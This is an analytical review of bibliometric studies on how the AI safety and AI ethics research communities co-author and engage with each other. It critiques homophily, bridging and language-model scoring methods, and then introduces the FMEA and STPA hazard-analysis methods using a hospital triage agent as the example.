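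| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

The author network includes only the 4,564 people in the last row, because a network of everyone was too sparse to analyse. Just over half of them are mixed, compared with 9 per cent of the people who wrote a single paper. Some of the difference is an artefact, since an author with ten safety papers counts as mixed if just one of them mentions "copyright" in passing. Even so, such a large mixed share is surprising given the headline claim of insularity.

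Half of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both safety and ethics. If authors had picked each paper's topic at random, the share would have been about 59 per cent among those with exactly two papers and higher among those with three or four, so people do specialise.

### Rebuilding the 83 per cent

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. For example, a network might have three safety researchers and three ethics researchers. The safety researchers have all written with one another, making three links. One ethics researcher has written with each of the other two, making two more. A single paper links a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 83 per cent.

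The same network looks more mixed when each group's links are counted separately. Of the four links that involve a safety researcher, three (75 per cent) are between two safety researchers. Of the three that involve an ethics researcher, two (67 per cent) are between two ethics researchers. Both shares are lower than the share for the whole network because the one link between the groups is counted in each group's smaller total.

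Roytburg and Miller happen to report almost exactly these proportions, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. We can rebuild their headline from those two numbers. Let x be the number of cross links, S the links within safety and E the links within ethics:

- S ÷ (S + x) = 0.735, so S = 2.774x
- E ÷ (E + x) = 0.682, so E = 2.145x
- (S + E) ÷ (S + E + x) = 4.92x ÷ 5.92x = 83.1 per cent

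More than a quarter of the links involving a safety researcher connect them to an ethics researcher, and nearly a third of those involving an ethics researcher connect them to a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller use the word "schism", but "more than a quarter" sounds much less like one than "over four out of five", though both describe the same network.

The sum works only if everyone in it counts as either safety or ethics. It also reproduces the study's other nine overall homophily figures to within rounding. Roytburg and Miller can't have left out the 2,328 mixed authors, even though they write of authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". By their scoring, a pure safety author has only papers that score 1, and a pure ethics author has only papers that score 0. A paper they wrote together would have to score both, so no paper could link the two groups, and a network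 of pure authors would have a homophily of 100 per cent.

The paper does not explain how it classified researchers who work on both safety and ethics. It must have put at least some of them on one side or the other, perhaps according to which kind of keyword came up more often. The code and data are public, so somebody could find out by running the code. The 83.1 per cent may well include people who split their time 55 to 45 between safety and ethics, and a paper written by two such people would count as evidence of insularity.

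### What would chance produce?

The network has a homophily of 83 per cent, meaning that 83 per cent of co-authorship links are within a group and about 17 per cent are between safety and ethics researchers. Safety researchers account for about 55 per cent of the link ends and ethics researchers for 45 per cent. Random mixing would therefore put 0.553² + 0.447², or about 51 per cent, of links within a group and 49 per cent between the groups. By this measure, safety and ethics researchers write together about a third as often as they would if they chose co-authors without regard to group.

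That comparison is unfair to the researchers, though, because their labels come from the same papers that link them as co-authors. Two people whose only papers are two they wrote together will always get the same label.

A weaker version of this effect occurs throughout the network. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each has written two papers, one of them with a colleague, and anyone with one paper of each kind is labelled by another coin toss. If the joint paper is about safety, each of the two has a three-quarters chance of the label "safety". Their labels then match (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5 per cent of the time, even though nobody prefers to work with their own side.

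Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among the authors, and homophily was far higher in the actual network than in the shuffled ones. But shuffling removes both the built-in matching and any real divide, so the check can't separate their effects. The right baseline is above 51 per cent, and probably above 60.

In the second network, the points are papers, and two papers are linked if they share an author. This avoids the problem because each paper's label comes from its own keywords, which a link can't influence. Homophily, the share of links that join papers with the same label, is 71.2 per cent in this network, compared with about 52 per cent under random mixing. More than half of the links involving a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper.

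Roytburg and Miller think the lower figure reflects a few bridging authors, who make the literature look more integrated than its authors are. Some of the extra homophily among authors may instead have come from the labelling. The paper network measures something slightly different, whether the same person writes both kinds of paper, but it is the cleaner measure and still shows a clear divide.

Neither figure comes with a comparison to other fields. Researchers in computer vision and in speech, for example, presumably also write mostly with others in their own field. Without figures for a few such pairs, we can't tell whether safety and ethics researchers write together unusually rarely or about as often as researchers in other pairs of specialisms.

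### How long is the chain between them?

People who have never written together may still be linked through a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller worked out what share of pairs such a chain could join, depending on its length:

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
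| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise the 16.9 per cent because they would expect 21.5 per cent if the labels were random. But in the same row, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers are. Ethics researchers have few connections to anyone, including each other. At seven links, the cross-community figure is within a percentage point of the average for the two communities, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

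The 21.5 per cent figure also looks too high. Shuffling labels among only the safety and ethics authors should give the average over all the pairs in the row, which is about 18.6 per cent with 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors. The most likely explanation is that the shuffle also gave labels to mixed authors, who have probably written more papers and so have shorter chains to everyone. Measured against 18.6 per cent, the shortfall is less than two points.

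A further test accounted for how many papers each pair of co-authors had written together. Chains of co-authors between the communities were again somewhat longer than chains within them, although Roytburg and Miller call the averages "superficially similar". Together, these results suggest a fairly shallow divide.

### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller claim that contact between safety and ethics depends on a handful of people. They traced the shortest chains between safety authors and ethics authors, and counted how many passed through the best-connected people in the network. The top 1 per cent, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of these chains.

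But co-authorship networks usually have hubs, such as the heads of large laboratories who put their names to dozens of papers. Chains between any two groups tend to run through them. Roytburg and Miller made two comparisons that help to separate this from the effect of the border:

| Share of cross-community chains passing through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
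| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Shuffling keeps every link but assigns the safety and ethics labels at random, so 52.9 per cent is what we would find between two groups chosen without regard to field. The division between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points, a small but statistically significant effect. Rewiring keeps each person's number of co-authors but changes who they are. The real network is much more centralised than the rewired one, so the number of co-authors doesn't fully explain the hubs' position. The additional centralisation has little to do with which field anyone is in.

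According to the abstract, "just 5% of papers" account for more than 85 per cent of bridging connections. The corresponding figure in the results, 88.1 per cent, is for authors and is barely higher than the figure for random labels.

Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors and counted again. After 100 removals, the share of chains passing through the top 1 per cent fell to zero, and they concluded that the exchange between the fields is extremely fragile. But the share also fell to zero in the shuffled and rewired networks, probably because the top 1 per cent is only 46 people and the test had already removed all of them. Chains between the communities still existed, and 81.8 per cent of them passed through the top 5 per cent.

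The homophily figures better support a milder version of the claim. Removing the 400 best-connected authors, about 9 per cent of the network, raises homophily from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent, so the share of co-authorship links between the two fields falls from about 17 to 9 per cent. Prominent researchers do a disproportionate share of the cross-field work, but the fields would still be connected without them.

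### Who is in the sample?

All these numbers describe people who publish at large AI conferences. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, company reports and preprints. They had sensible reasons for excluding preprints, which are not peer-reviewed and often reappear as conference papers. But the exclusion removes much of the long-term risk community's work, along with everything on its forums. There is also no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone, as *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* points out, so safety has no counterpart to FAccT in the data.

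The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the three largest conferences, came out too late for Roytburg and Miller's study. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years, and found that 2025 added the most safety papers. Safety papers more than doubled, from 580 in 2024 to 1,282 in 2025, and outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

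The "safety" and "ethics" labels also cover different people from those who argued over the pause letter. Silva's ethics class closely matches Roytburg and Miller's, but Silva puts robustness and explainability in a separate class, while Roytburg and Miller count both as safety. Many of the "safety" authors in Roytburg and Miller's network may study corrupted images and have no view on extinction. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 papers. Even if all of them were pure ethics, more than half of the pure ethics papers would still come from technical conferences, where a paper could be included because it matched a keyword such as "hate speech" or "deepfakes".

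The network mostly shows how technical researchers on two sets of topics work together. The method exaggerates the distance between the two groups, but the network largely omits the people who distrust each other most, who could be much further apart.

Other definitions would shift or remove the boundary between safety and ethics research. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022. Prominent clusters among these articles include algorithmic fairness and gender bias. By that definition, many of the ethics researchers in Roytburg and Miller's network would count as safety researchers.

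Silva's data also show that when safety and ethics researchers publish at the same conference, it is usually one on machine learning or language processing. Of 2,182 safety papers, 97.1 per cent appeared at these technical conferences, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences in the sample. Ethics researchers published 65.8 per cent of their papers at the technical conferences, and the share at ethics conferences fell from 40 per cent in 2020–22 to 32 per cent in 2023–25.

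Roytburg and Miller pooled all six years into one network, so their figures can't show whether the communities are becoming more or less integrated. A good deal could have changed over that period, as the number of relevant papers Roytburg and Miller found rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Calculating homophily separately for each year should not be difficult with the data they have released.

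### People who change jobs

In 2026, a team of social science doctoral students released a second network, which covers AI safety alone. They chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their choices against four reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95 per cent of the authors belong to a single connected network. Roytburg and Miller's much broader sample appears less connected, with only 40 per cent of pairs of safety researchers joined by seven links or fewer. The two measures differ, but the contrast makes sense if the best-known safety papers come from one community while safety research at conferences comes from many separate groups.

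The students were mainly interested in who connects universities, companies and non-profits. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but collaborated less widely than the elite universities. Fewer than one in ten authors had different affiliations on different papers, yet they made up more than 60 per cent of the authors who most often linked other authors. Most had changed jobs in mid-career, often between a university and a company.

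People who move can keep their old co-authors and gain new ones, which may partly explain why bridges tend to have several affiliations. But part of the result is automatic, because being a bridge and having several affiliations both require at least two papers in the set. Someone with only one paper can't link their co-authors, who are already linked by that paper, and has no second paper on which to list a different employer. Most of the 1,815 authors probably have only one. A fair test would compare people with the same number of papers.

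Readers also told the students that 200 papers was too few. One objected that fellowship programmes such as MATS use mentors from elsewhere, which may make universities look more central than they are. The students accepted both points and plan to compare their results with a larger set of papers.

The network has no separate group of ethics researchers, so it doesn't directly show how often they write papers with safety researchers. But if changing jobs does lead to joint papers, that would help explain why the two groups write so few together, because the training programmes and donors that help people move around within AI safety seldom lead anyone into an ethics department.

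### Nobody has counted the safety engineers

None of the twelve conferences Roytburg and Miller studied is a safety engineering conference, and no published study appears to have measured how often safety engineers write papers with researchers from any of the other communities.

The closest attempts to measure co-authorship count topics instead. Askarpour (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, drew on safety engineering, software engineering and machine learning venues, and compared how much attention researchers gave to different ways of combining machine learning with safety-critical systems. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) covers 92 studies of reusable templates for safety arguments, and finds new templates for systems that use machine learning. This shows that engineers are interested in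 machine learning, but they could write about it without co-authors from that field.

These networks leave out a large literature. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Who funds engineering safety research?* (2025) found 15,705 papers on engineering safety between January 2015 and July 2025, even though its search excluded road and aerospace safety. Engineering journals published 62 per cent of them and computer science publications 8 per cent. Machine learning was the fastest-growing topic, but mostly as a tool that engineers use, for example to detect faults in machinery. The analysis covers co-authorship between countries but not between disciplines.

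Geography may also be an obstacle to joint papers. Researchers in China were first authors of 6,480 of those papers, compared with 1,332 for the United States, and only a fifth of the Chinese papers had a foreign co-author. In ETO's count of AI safety articles, 40 per cent had American authors and 12 per cent had Chinese ones. The two counts use different periods and definitions, but that can't explain the whole gap. Many of the people who write about engineering safety live on a different continent from many of those who write about AI safety, so writing a paper together would mean working across countries as well as disciplines.

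Someone could easily make a first count of joint papers by searching the proceedings of SAFECOMP, a long-running conference on computer safety and reliability, for the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data.

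## Do safety and ethics papers take up each other's problems?

Safety researchers can work on ethics problems without co-authoring papers with ethics researchers, so co-authorship is a poor guide to whether the fields share ideas. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (posted in March 2026 and revised that October), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 ethics papers, all from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers, partly from the output of 35 laboratories and institutes. They then used a language model to score how each paper treated the other field.

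By those scores, 95.4 per cent of the papers are disengaged, meaning that they ignore the other field or touch on it only lightly. Many of them still study the same problems as papers in the other field.

### Four ways to treat another field

Each paper got two scores, one for engagement and one for integration. In slightly simplified form, the scales were:

| Score | Engagement with the other field | Integration of the two fields' ideas |
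|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never discusses it | Works within one field, or treats the other only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites it in passing | Uses topics from both as technical ingredients, or keeps the other field's concerns separate |
| 3 | Discusses its positions at length | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
| 4 | Makes its positions the main subject | Builds a joint framework, method or policy for both |

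Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as high. They classed papers that scored low on both engagement and integration as "disengagement", and papers that scored high on both as "critical bridging". Papers with high engagement and low integration were "radical confrontation", and those with low engagement and high integration were "compartmentalized coexistence".

Technical papers in one field normally don't take up the other field's problems. One ethics paper in the collection tests whether a ranking of candidates could plausibly have come from a fair sampling procedure, and there is no particular reason for it to discuss loss of control. Sometimes the two fields use the same word for unrelated things. In one paper from the safety collection, "alignment" refers to whether gradients (the adjustments that training makes to a model) point in the same direction.

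*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which Raji and colleagues presented at FAccT in 2022, is a good example of radical confrontation. It argues that worries about losing control of AI assume a level of functionality that deployed systems often lack. Confrontation from the safety side is rarer and takes different forms. One paper rejects all attempts to build moral reasoning into machines, arguing that we need machines to be stable and safe but don't need them to be ethical agents. Much of the confrontation is about how capable AI can become, and the sceptics' position on that question has weakened considerably since 2022.

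*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang and colleagues, falls under compartmentalized coexistence. Its premise is that developers should not be the only people who decide how a language model behaves, and it uses a public deliberation exercise to align one. This combines an ethical concern about participation with a safety method, but the paper contains little about safety researchers' main concerns.

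Critical bridging papers discuss the other field's positions and try to combine them with their own. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone describe "two seemingly separate communities" and argue that dividing research into near-term and long-term causes confusion and contributes to conflict. Varshney's *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024) addresses the safety question of how to align a language model, and argues that the values should come from the communities that will live with the model.

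### What the scores show

Nineteen papers had no full text available, which left 3,536. Only 163 of them fell outside disengagement:

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |

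Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Safety papers are nearly twice as likely as ethics papers to bridge the two fields, but this difference mostly disappears on closer examination, so it is not good evidence that safety researchers are more open-minded.

About 40 per cent of safety papers refer to ethics research, while 25 per cent of ethics papers refer to safety research. These references rarely lead to real discussion in either field. Among papers that refer to the other field, 5.4 per cent of safety papers and 4.8 per cent of ethics papers are bridging. Because these rates are similar, safety papers seem to bridge more often overall because they refer to the other field more often. Confrontation differs even among papers that refer to the other field, at 5.5 per cent of ethics papers and 0.9 per cent of safety papers.

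A paper can count as "disengaged" even if it uses the other field's concepts, methods or topics, because the language model was instructed not to treat such use as engagement. An ethics paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements, scores 1 for engagement unless it discusses what safety researchers think. A paper that combines a fairness measure with a robustness technique can score low on both scales. The 95.4 per cent therefore measures how rarely papers discuss the other field as a field, and it can include papers that take up that field's problems.

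Another part of the study comes closer to measuring shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies that each field studies, and papers from either field could receive labels from both sets of lists. Even among disengaged papers, 17 per cent of the labels on ethics papers and 28 per cent of those on safety papers came from the other field's lists. In the three rarer modes, 30 to 39 per cent of the labels on ethics papers and 56 to 61 per cent of those on safety papers did.

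Confrontational papers took up the other field's problems about as often as the coexisting ones did, presumably because it's hard to attack someone's view of a risk without discussing the risk. These percentages somewhat overstate the crossover because both lists include jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and interpretability, so a label for either topic could come from one list or the other. Still, a good deal of ordinary research deals with problems that both fields recognise.

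The keyword scores from the co-authorship study are consistent with this. Roytburg and Miller found vocabulary from both fields in 9 per cent of their papers, while 131 of the 3,536 papers here (3.7 per cent) score high on integration. The collections differ, so the comparison is loose, but sharing vocabulary appears to be more common than connecting the two fields' concerns.

### Whose values should a model follow?

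The papers that engage with the other field cluster around the question of values. They avoid the technical work of making models robust. The table gives the share of papers in each mode that address three kinds of remedy:

| Remedy | Bridging | Confronting | Disengaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning and human values | 30.5% | 31.3% | 9.9% |
| Reward modelling | 25.4% | 37.5% | 10.1% |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |

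Reward modelling usually means training a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then training the main model to score well with it. Safety researchers developed much of this work to make systems do what people want, and ethics researchers then ask which people. If one nurse wants a triage agent to put the sickest patients first and another wants nobody to wait more than two hours, their disagreement has to be resolved somehow to produce a single score, and the patients may never learn how.

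Bridging papers tend to accept the method and apply it to the ethical question, for example by changing whose preferences go into the score. Confrontational papers question whether a single target can represent contested values at all. In both cases, the two sides are discussing the same object, which is not true of most of the literature. Compartmentalized papers hardly differ from disengaged ones on these two topics.

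By contrast, none of the 59 bridging papers addresses robustness, though about twelve would if they addressed it as often as disengaged papers do. Research on noisy data and outliers is nearly as isolated. It accounts for only one of the 131 papers that score high on integration, although that result is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Robustness does raise ethical problems. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. In the same year, Ghazi and colleagues proved, for one class of learning problems, that making a learner both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A hospital could easily run into the first problem if it installed a filter to stop people manipulating the triage agent with misleading messages. The filter might also reject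 patients who describe their symptoms in unusual English, and those patients would wait longer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who bears the harm when they conflict.

Papers that reach across the divide discuss harms more often than disengaged papers do, but work on technical methods less often. Between 42 and 50 per cent of papers in the three rarer modes discuss discrimination and related harms, compared with 35 per cent of disengaged papers. Only 18 to 25 per cent of them work on fairness techniques, compared with 30 per cent of disengaged papers. Transparency shows a similar drop, with only two of the 59 bridging papers addressing methods for explaining or interpreting models. A tool that serves both fields is therefore probably to be found in a paper that never mentions the divide. None of these individual differences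 is statistically significant after the same correction, but they all run in the same direction.

### Separate problems and shared ones

Some topics appear almost entirely on one side. Racial disparity, facial recognition, recourse (a person's ability to get an automated decision changed) and methods for involving affected people in the design process appear only in the ethics papers. Recursive self-improvement, secret collusion between AI agents, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer come up mostly in the safety papers. The study's lists of exclusive topics slightly overstate the divide. The study lists machine unlearning, which removes specific information from a trained model, as a safety-only topic, but elsewhere cites an AIES paper on it.

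Other problems appear on both sides, but with different questions attached:

| Shared problem | What ethics papers tend to ask | What safety papers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can the person affected understand the decision and act on it? | What is the model computing, and can we monitor or control it? |
| Training data | Did people consent, and is any of it illegal or abusive? | What does the model memorise, and how well does it generalise? |
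| Changing conditions | Does the model stay fair? | Does the model keep working? |
| Openly released models | Who is accountable for them? | Who could misuse them? |

AI safety and ethics researchers share several interpretability methods, but their fields have not merged. Both use saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered most to a decision, and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed it. Both also use autoencoders, networks that compress information and reconstruct it, though ethics researchers use them to look for bias in what a model has learned and safety researchers use them to find the concepts it uses. Circuit analysis, which traces how a model's internal parts combine to produce an answer, has not spread widely in ethics. That is understandable, since a patient who wants to be seen sooner can use a counterfactual ("you would have been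 rated urgent if your temperature had been recorded") but not a circuit diagram.

The two fields come closer to making the same argument about the validity of benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and it is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. Eriksson and colleagues observe in a 2025 AIES paper that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they are meant to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues, at the same conference, add that a benchmark can record what a model does without measuring how the model affects its users.

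From the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) examined probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect whether the model represents a sentence as true. They found that a probe might instead be detecting something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation, so a researcher who used it as a lie detector could be measuring grammar.

Either criticism could apply to the Jabalpur triage agent, whose rating matched the dataset's label for 69 per cent of patients without a medical history. An ethics researcher might ask whether the labels are fair to patients whose symptoms doctors tend to underrate. A safety researcher might ask whether the model had already seen similar cases in training, or had learned a shortcut that would fail in another hospital. Both want to know whether 69 per cent agreement is evidence of good triage, and they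 could share most of the work of finding out.

Among the 163 papers in the rarer modes, about three-quarters of those from each field discuss what counts as good evidence for a claim about safety. Evaluation in particular comes up in 67 per cent of the compartmentalized papers, 49 per cent of the bridging ones and 34 per cent of the confrontational ones. So the fields agree here without much direct discussion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the largest opportunity for bridging is a joint account of what evaluations can establish. This seems right, because it wouldn't require anyone to change their mind about extinction or social justice.

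Only six of the 163 papers discuss another problem the two groups share, which is what happens when many AI systems fail together. Safety researchers worry that systems that are safe alone may behave badly in a group, and some ethics papers point out that agents built from the same components can share the same weaknesses. Both groups could study a case such as a thousand hospitals using the same triage model.

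Some evidence suggests that the two literatures are becoming more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each paper into a list of numbers representing its content and compared the lists year by year. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers rose over time, mostly because safety papers moved closer to the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. Another likely cause is that much of the work in both fields is now on the same language models. Either could raise the similarity even if researchers in each field read no more of the other's work than before.

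### How reliable are the scores?

To check the language model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two judges would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

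Kappa is 1 when two judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of papers and would agree on 60 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.5. The first comparison gave 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which are "moderate" and "fair" by the usual rule of thumb. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, both "substantial" by the same rule.

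The second pair of numbers is only slightly reassuring, because a person who reads the model's explanation may correct a real mistake or may just be persuaded by a fluent argument, and kappa rises in both cases. The earlier figures better show how well the model and a careful reader agree independently. In the study's defence, the 272 papers were much harder to score than the typical paper, because they included every paper that the model had put in a rare mode.

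The main finding, that most papers are disengaged, holds despite these doubts. Even if all 100 of the randomly chosen papers really were disengaged, up to about 3 per cent of the other papers classed as disengaged, or roughly 100 papers, could still be in the wrong group, given the sample size. Moving them to the rarer modes would lower the disengaged share from 95.4 to about 92.5 per cent, which should not change anyone's view of the field much.

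The smaller findings are less certain. The difference in bridging is 38 papers against 21 (p = 0.035), and it would no longer be statistically significant by the usual threshold if two or three of those 38 were removed. The difference in confrontation, 26 papers against 6, is much more robust.

Compartmentalized coexistence is the hardest mode to identify. Under the scoring instructions, combining a fairness metric with a robustness technique counts as integration only if the paper treats each as its own field's concern and connects them. Yet one of the study's examples of this highly integrated mode unifies fairness, robustness and causality in a single metric and discusses ethical concerns only in its motivation. A strict reader could reasonably call that paper disengaged. The initial kappa for integration was 0.38, so other papers' classifications are probably open to similar dispute.

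A language model also did the detailed coding of what the 163 papers argue, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare its coding with independent human judgements. It recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies. About 71 per cent endorsed the risk or remedy, 26 per cent accepted it with conditions, and only 1.4 per cent, or about 17, contested it. That is surprisingly few, given that 32 of the papers are confrontational. Perhaps those papers accept the risks and mostly object to how others rank and describe them, or the model may have under-recorded disagreement.

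The collection also leaves out much of the writing where we would expect engagement, friendly or hostile. It doesn't include the TESCREAL paper among the ethics papers, because that appeared in First Monday, or the forums where long-term researchers argue about their critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research, although they call it a natural candidate for bridging. Confrontation and bridging are therefore probably both more common than they are in the table.

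The most serious gap, as in the co-authorship study, is the lack of a baseline from other pairs of fields. If a similar study of computer security and software engineering also found 95 per cent disengagement, the result for safety and ethics would be unremarkable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their data and code, so somebody could fairly easily run the same instructions on another pair of fields.

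A baseline is especially important because the safety collection is so broad. It includes papers on machine translation and on learning rates in reinforcement learning, which few people would recognise as part of the safety debate. A paper about learning rates doesn't discuss AI ethics, but it probably doesn't discuss AI safety either. The most common label from the safety list of risks is "suboptimal modeling choices", which appears 282 times, compared with 120 for risks from instrumental goals and 34 for agents that resist being shut down.

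### How safety research can be both broad and disengaged

An earlier review by the same two researchers, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), reached what sounds like the opposite result. It found that peer-reviewed safety research covered far more than its reputation for focusing on superintelligence would suggest. Writing for a policy audience in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reported that only a very small fraction of the review's 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a way to reduce some risk.

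For their review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of published research for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations to and from 11 influential papers. They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, and sorted the rest into eight types of risk.

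The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers. The next six groups, from largest to smallest, covered systems that people can't monitor properly, systems whose designers specified the wrong requirements, weak control over an agent's goals, dangerous exploration by agents that learn through trial and error, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change over time. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on extinction. Most of the work was practical. The most common kind of paper presented an algorithm and test results, while only about a tenth offered theoretical algorithms with mathematical proofs. Tests on physical robots were rare.

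Both results can be true because they measure different things. The 2025 review counted the topics that safety researchers study, while the 2026 study mainly examined whether their papers discuss the ethics field. Researchers can study dozens of problems and still seldom discuss neighbouring fields.

The breadth that the review found lies mostly in engineering topics, such as noisy labels, corrupted images, attacks on classifiers, and keeping robots from breaking things while they learn. These topics almost never appear in bridging papers. By this measure, the safety research least concerned with extinction is further from ethics than research on whose values a model should follow, which long-term researchers also care about.

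Some of the contrast also arises because AI safety has no agreed definition, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. The 2025 review searched across disciplines and included papers on privacy and on violations of ethical principles, so it counted some of the ethics community's concerns as part of safety. The 2026 study put FAccT and AIES papers in one collection and safety papers in another, then looked for contact between them. The same privacy article could therefore be evidence of a broad safety field in the first study and of a separate ethics field in the second.

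Kasirzadeh argued in 2025 that a broader view of safety would make coalitions easier, because ethicists and engineers would see their expertise recognised. That may well be true in policy, which she was writing about. In research, the field was already broad when she wrote, but that breadth had led few papers to discuss ethicists' views. For example, someone who makes image classifiers robust to noise can count as a safety researcher under the broader definition without reading any papers from FAccT.

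## Does hazard analysis from safety engineering work on AI?

Hazard analysis works on AI when the AI has a defined job in a setting that can be described, such as a hospital waiting room or one company's research department. Researchers who tried it in such settings found dangers that a test of the model would miss, mostly in how people and software rely on each other. It works less well on a general-purpose model whose developer can't know what people will use it for. These studies listed plausible dangers, but none followed an AI system into use to see whether the analysis prevented any harm.

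### How a reliable part can be unsafe

The older methods of safety engineering look for parts that break. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, engineers go through a machine or process piece by piece and ask how each piece could fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply the scores:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

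A failure that scores 9, 3 and 4 gets 108 when the scores are multiplied, and the engineers deal with the highest-scoring failures first. This works well for a car tyre, but it can miss an accident in which nothing breaks.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, the computer registers the vibration as touchdown, and it switches off the thruster while the craft is still in the air. Legs normally vibrate when they unfold, and the computer is supposed to cut the thruster on touchdown, so each part could have passed its own test and the craft would still have crashed.

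Accidents like this are why Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, not of its parts. Her best-known lesson, which Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to AI, is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". In Dobbe's examples, a facial recognition system can work perfectly and help a government persecute a minority, while weather forecasts for aircraft are often wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

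The facial recognition example stretches "safety" to cover deliberate abuse, which many engineers would treat as a separate problem. The lander example supports the same point without involving abuse. Reliability still matters. A triage model that misses fewer emergencies makes a hospital safer if nothing else changes, but Leveson argues that other things often do change.

### STPA in four steps

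System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller is a person, team or program that gives commands. It uses feedback to update its "process model", which is its picture of the thing it controls. In the lander computer's process model, for example, the lander was already on the ground. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method for working engineers. They might apply its four steps to the hospital's triage agent as follows.

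Hazard analysis requires engineers to define losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people involved refuse to accept, and a hazard is a state that could lead to one. Engineers choose hazards that they can do something about. The hospital can't prevent a heatwave that fills the waiting room, but it can plan for a full one, so the hazard is having no plan. Engineers then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, which is a rule the system must follow.

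| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies or suffers injury while waiting | A patient gets worse in the low-urgency queue and nobody notices | Staff must reassess every waiting patient at set intervals |
| Some patients always wait far longer than others | The agent can move the same patient back any number of times | The agent must not push anyone past a maximum wait |
| Doctors spend time on the wrong patients | More patients have a high rating than six doctors can see in time | The agent must alert managers before high ratings exceed capacity |

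**Draw the control structure.** The engineer maps who commands whom, and what each controller hears back.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Set staffing, maximum waits and rules for using the agent | Weekly waiting times, complaints |
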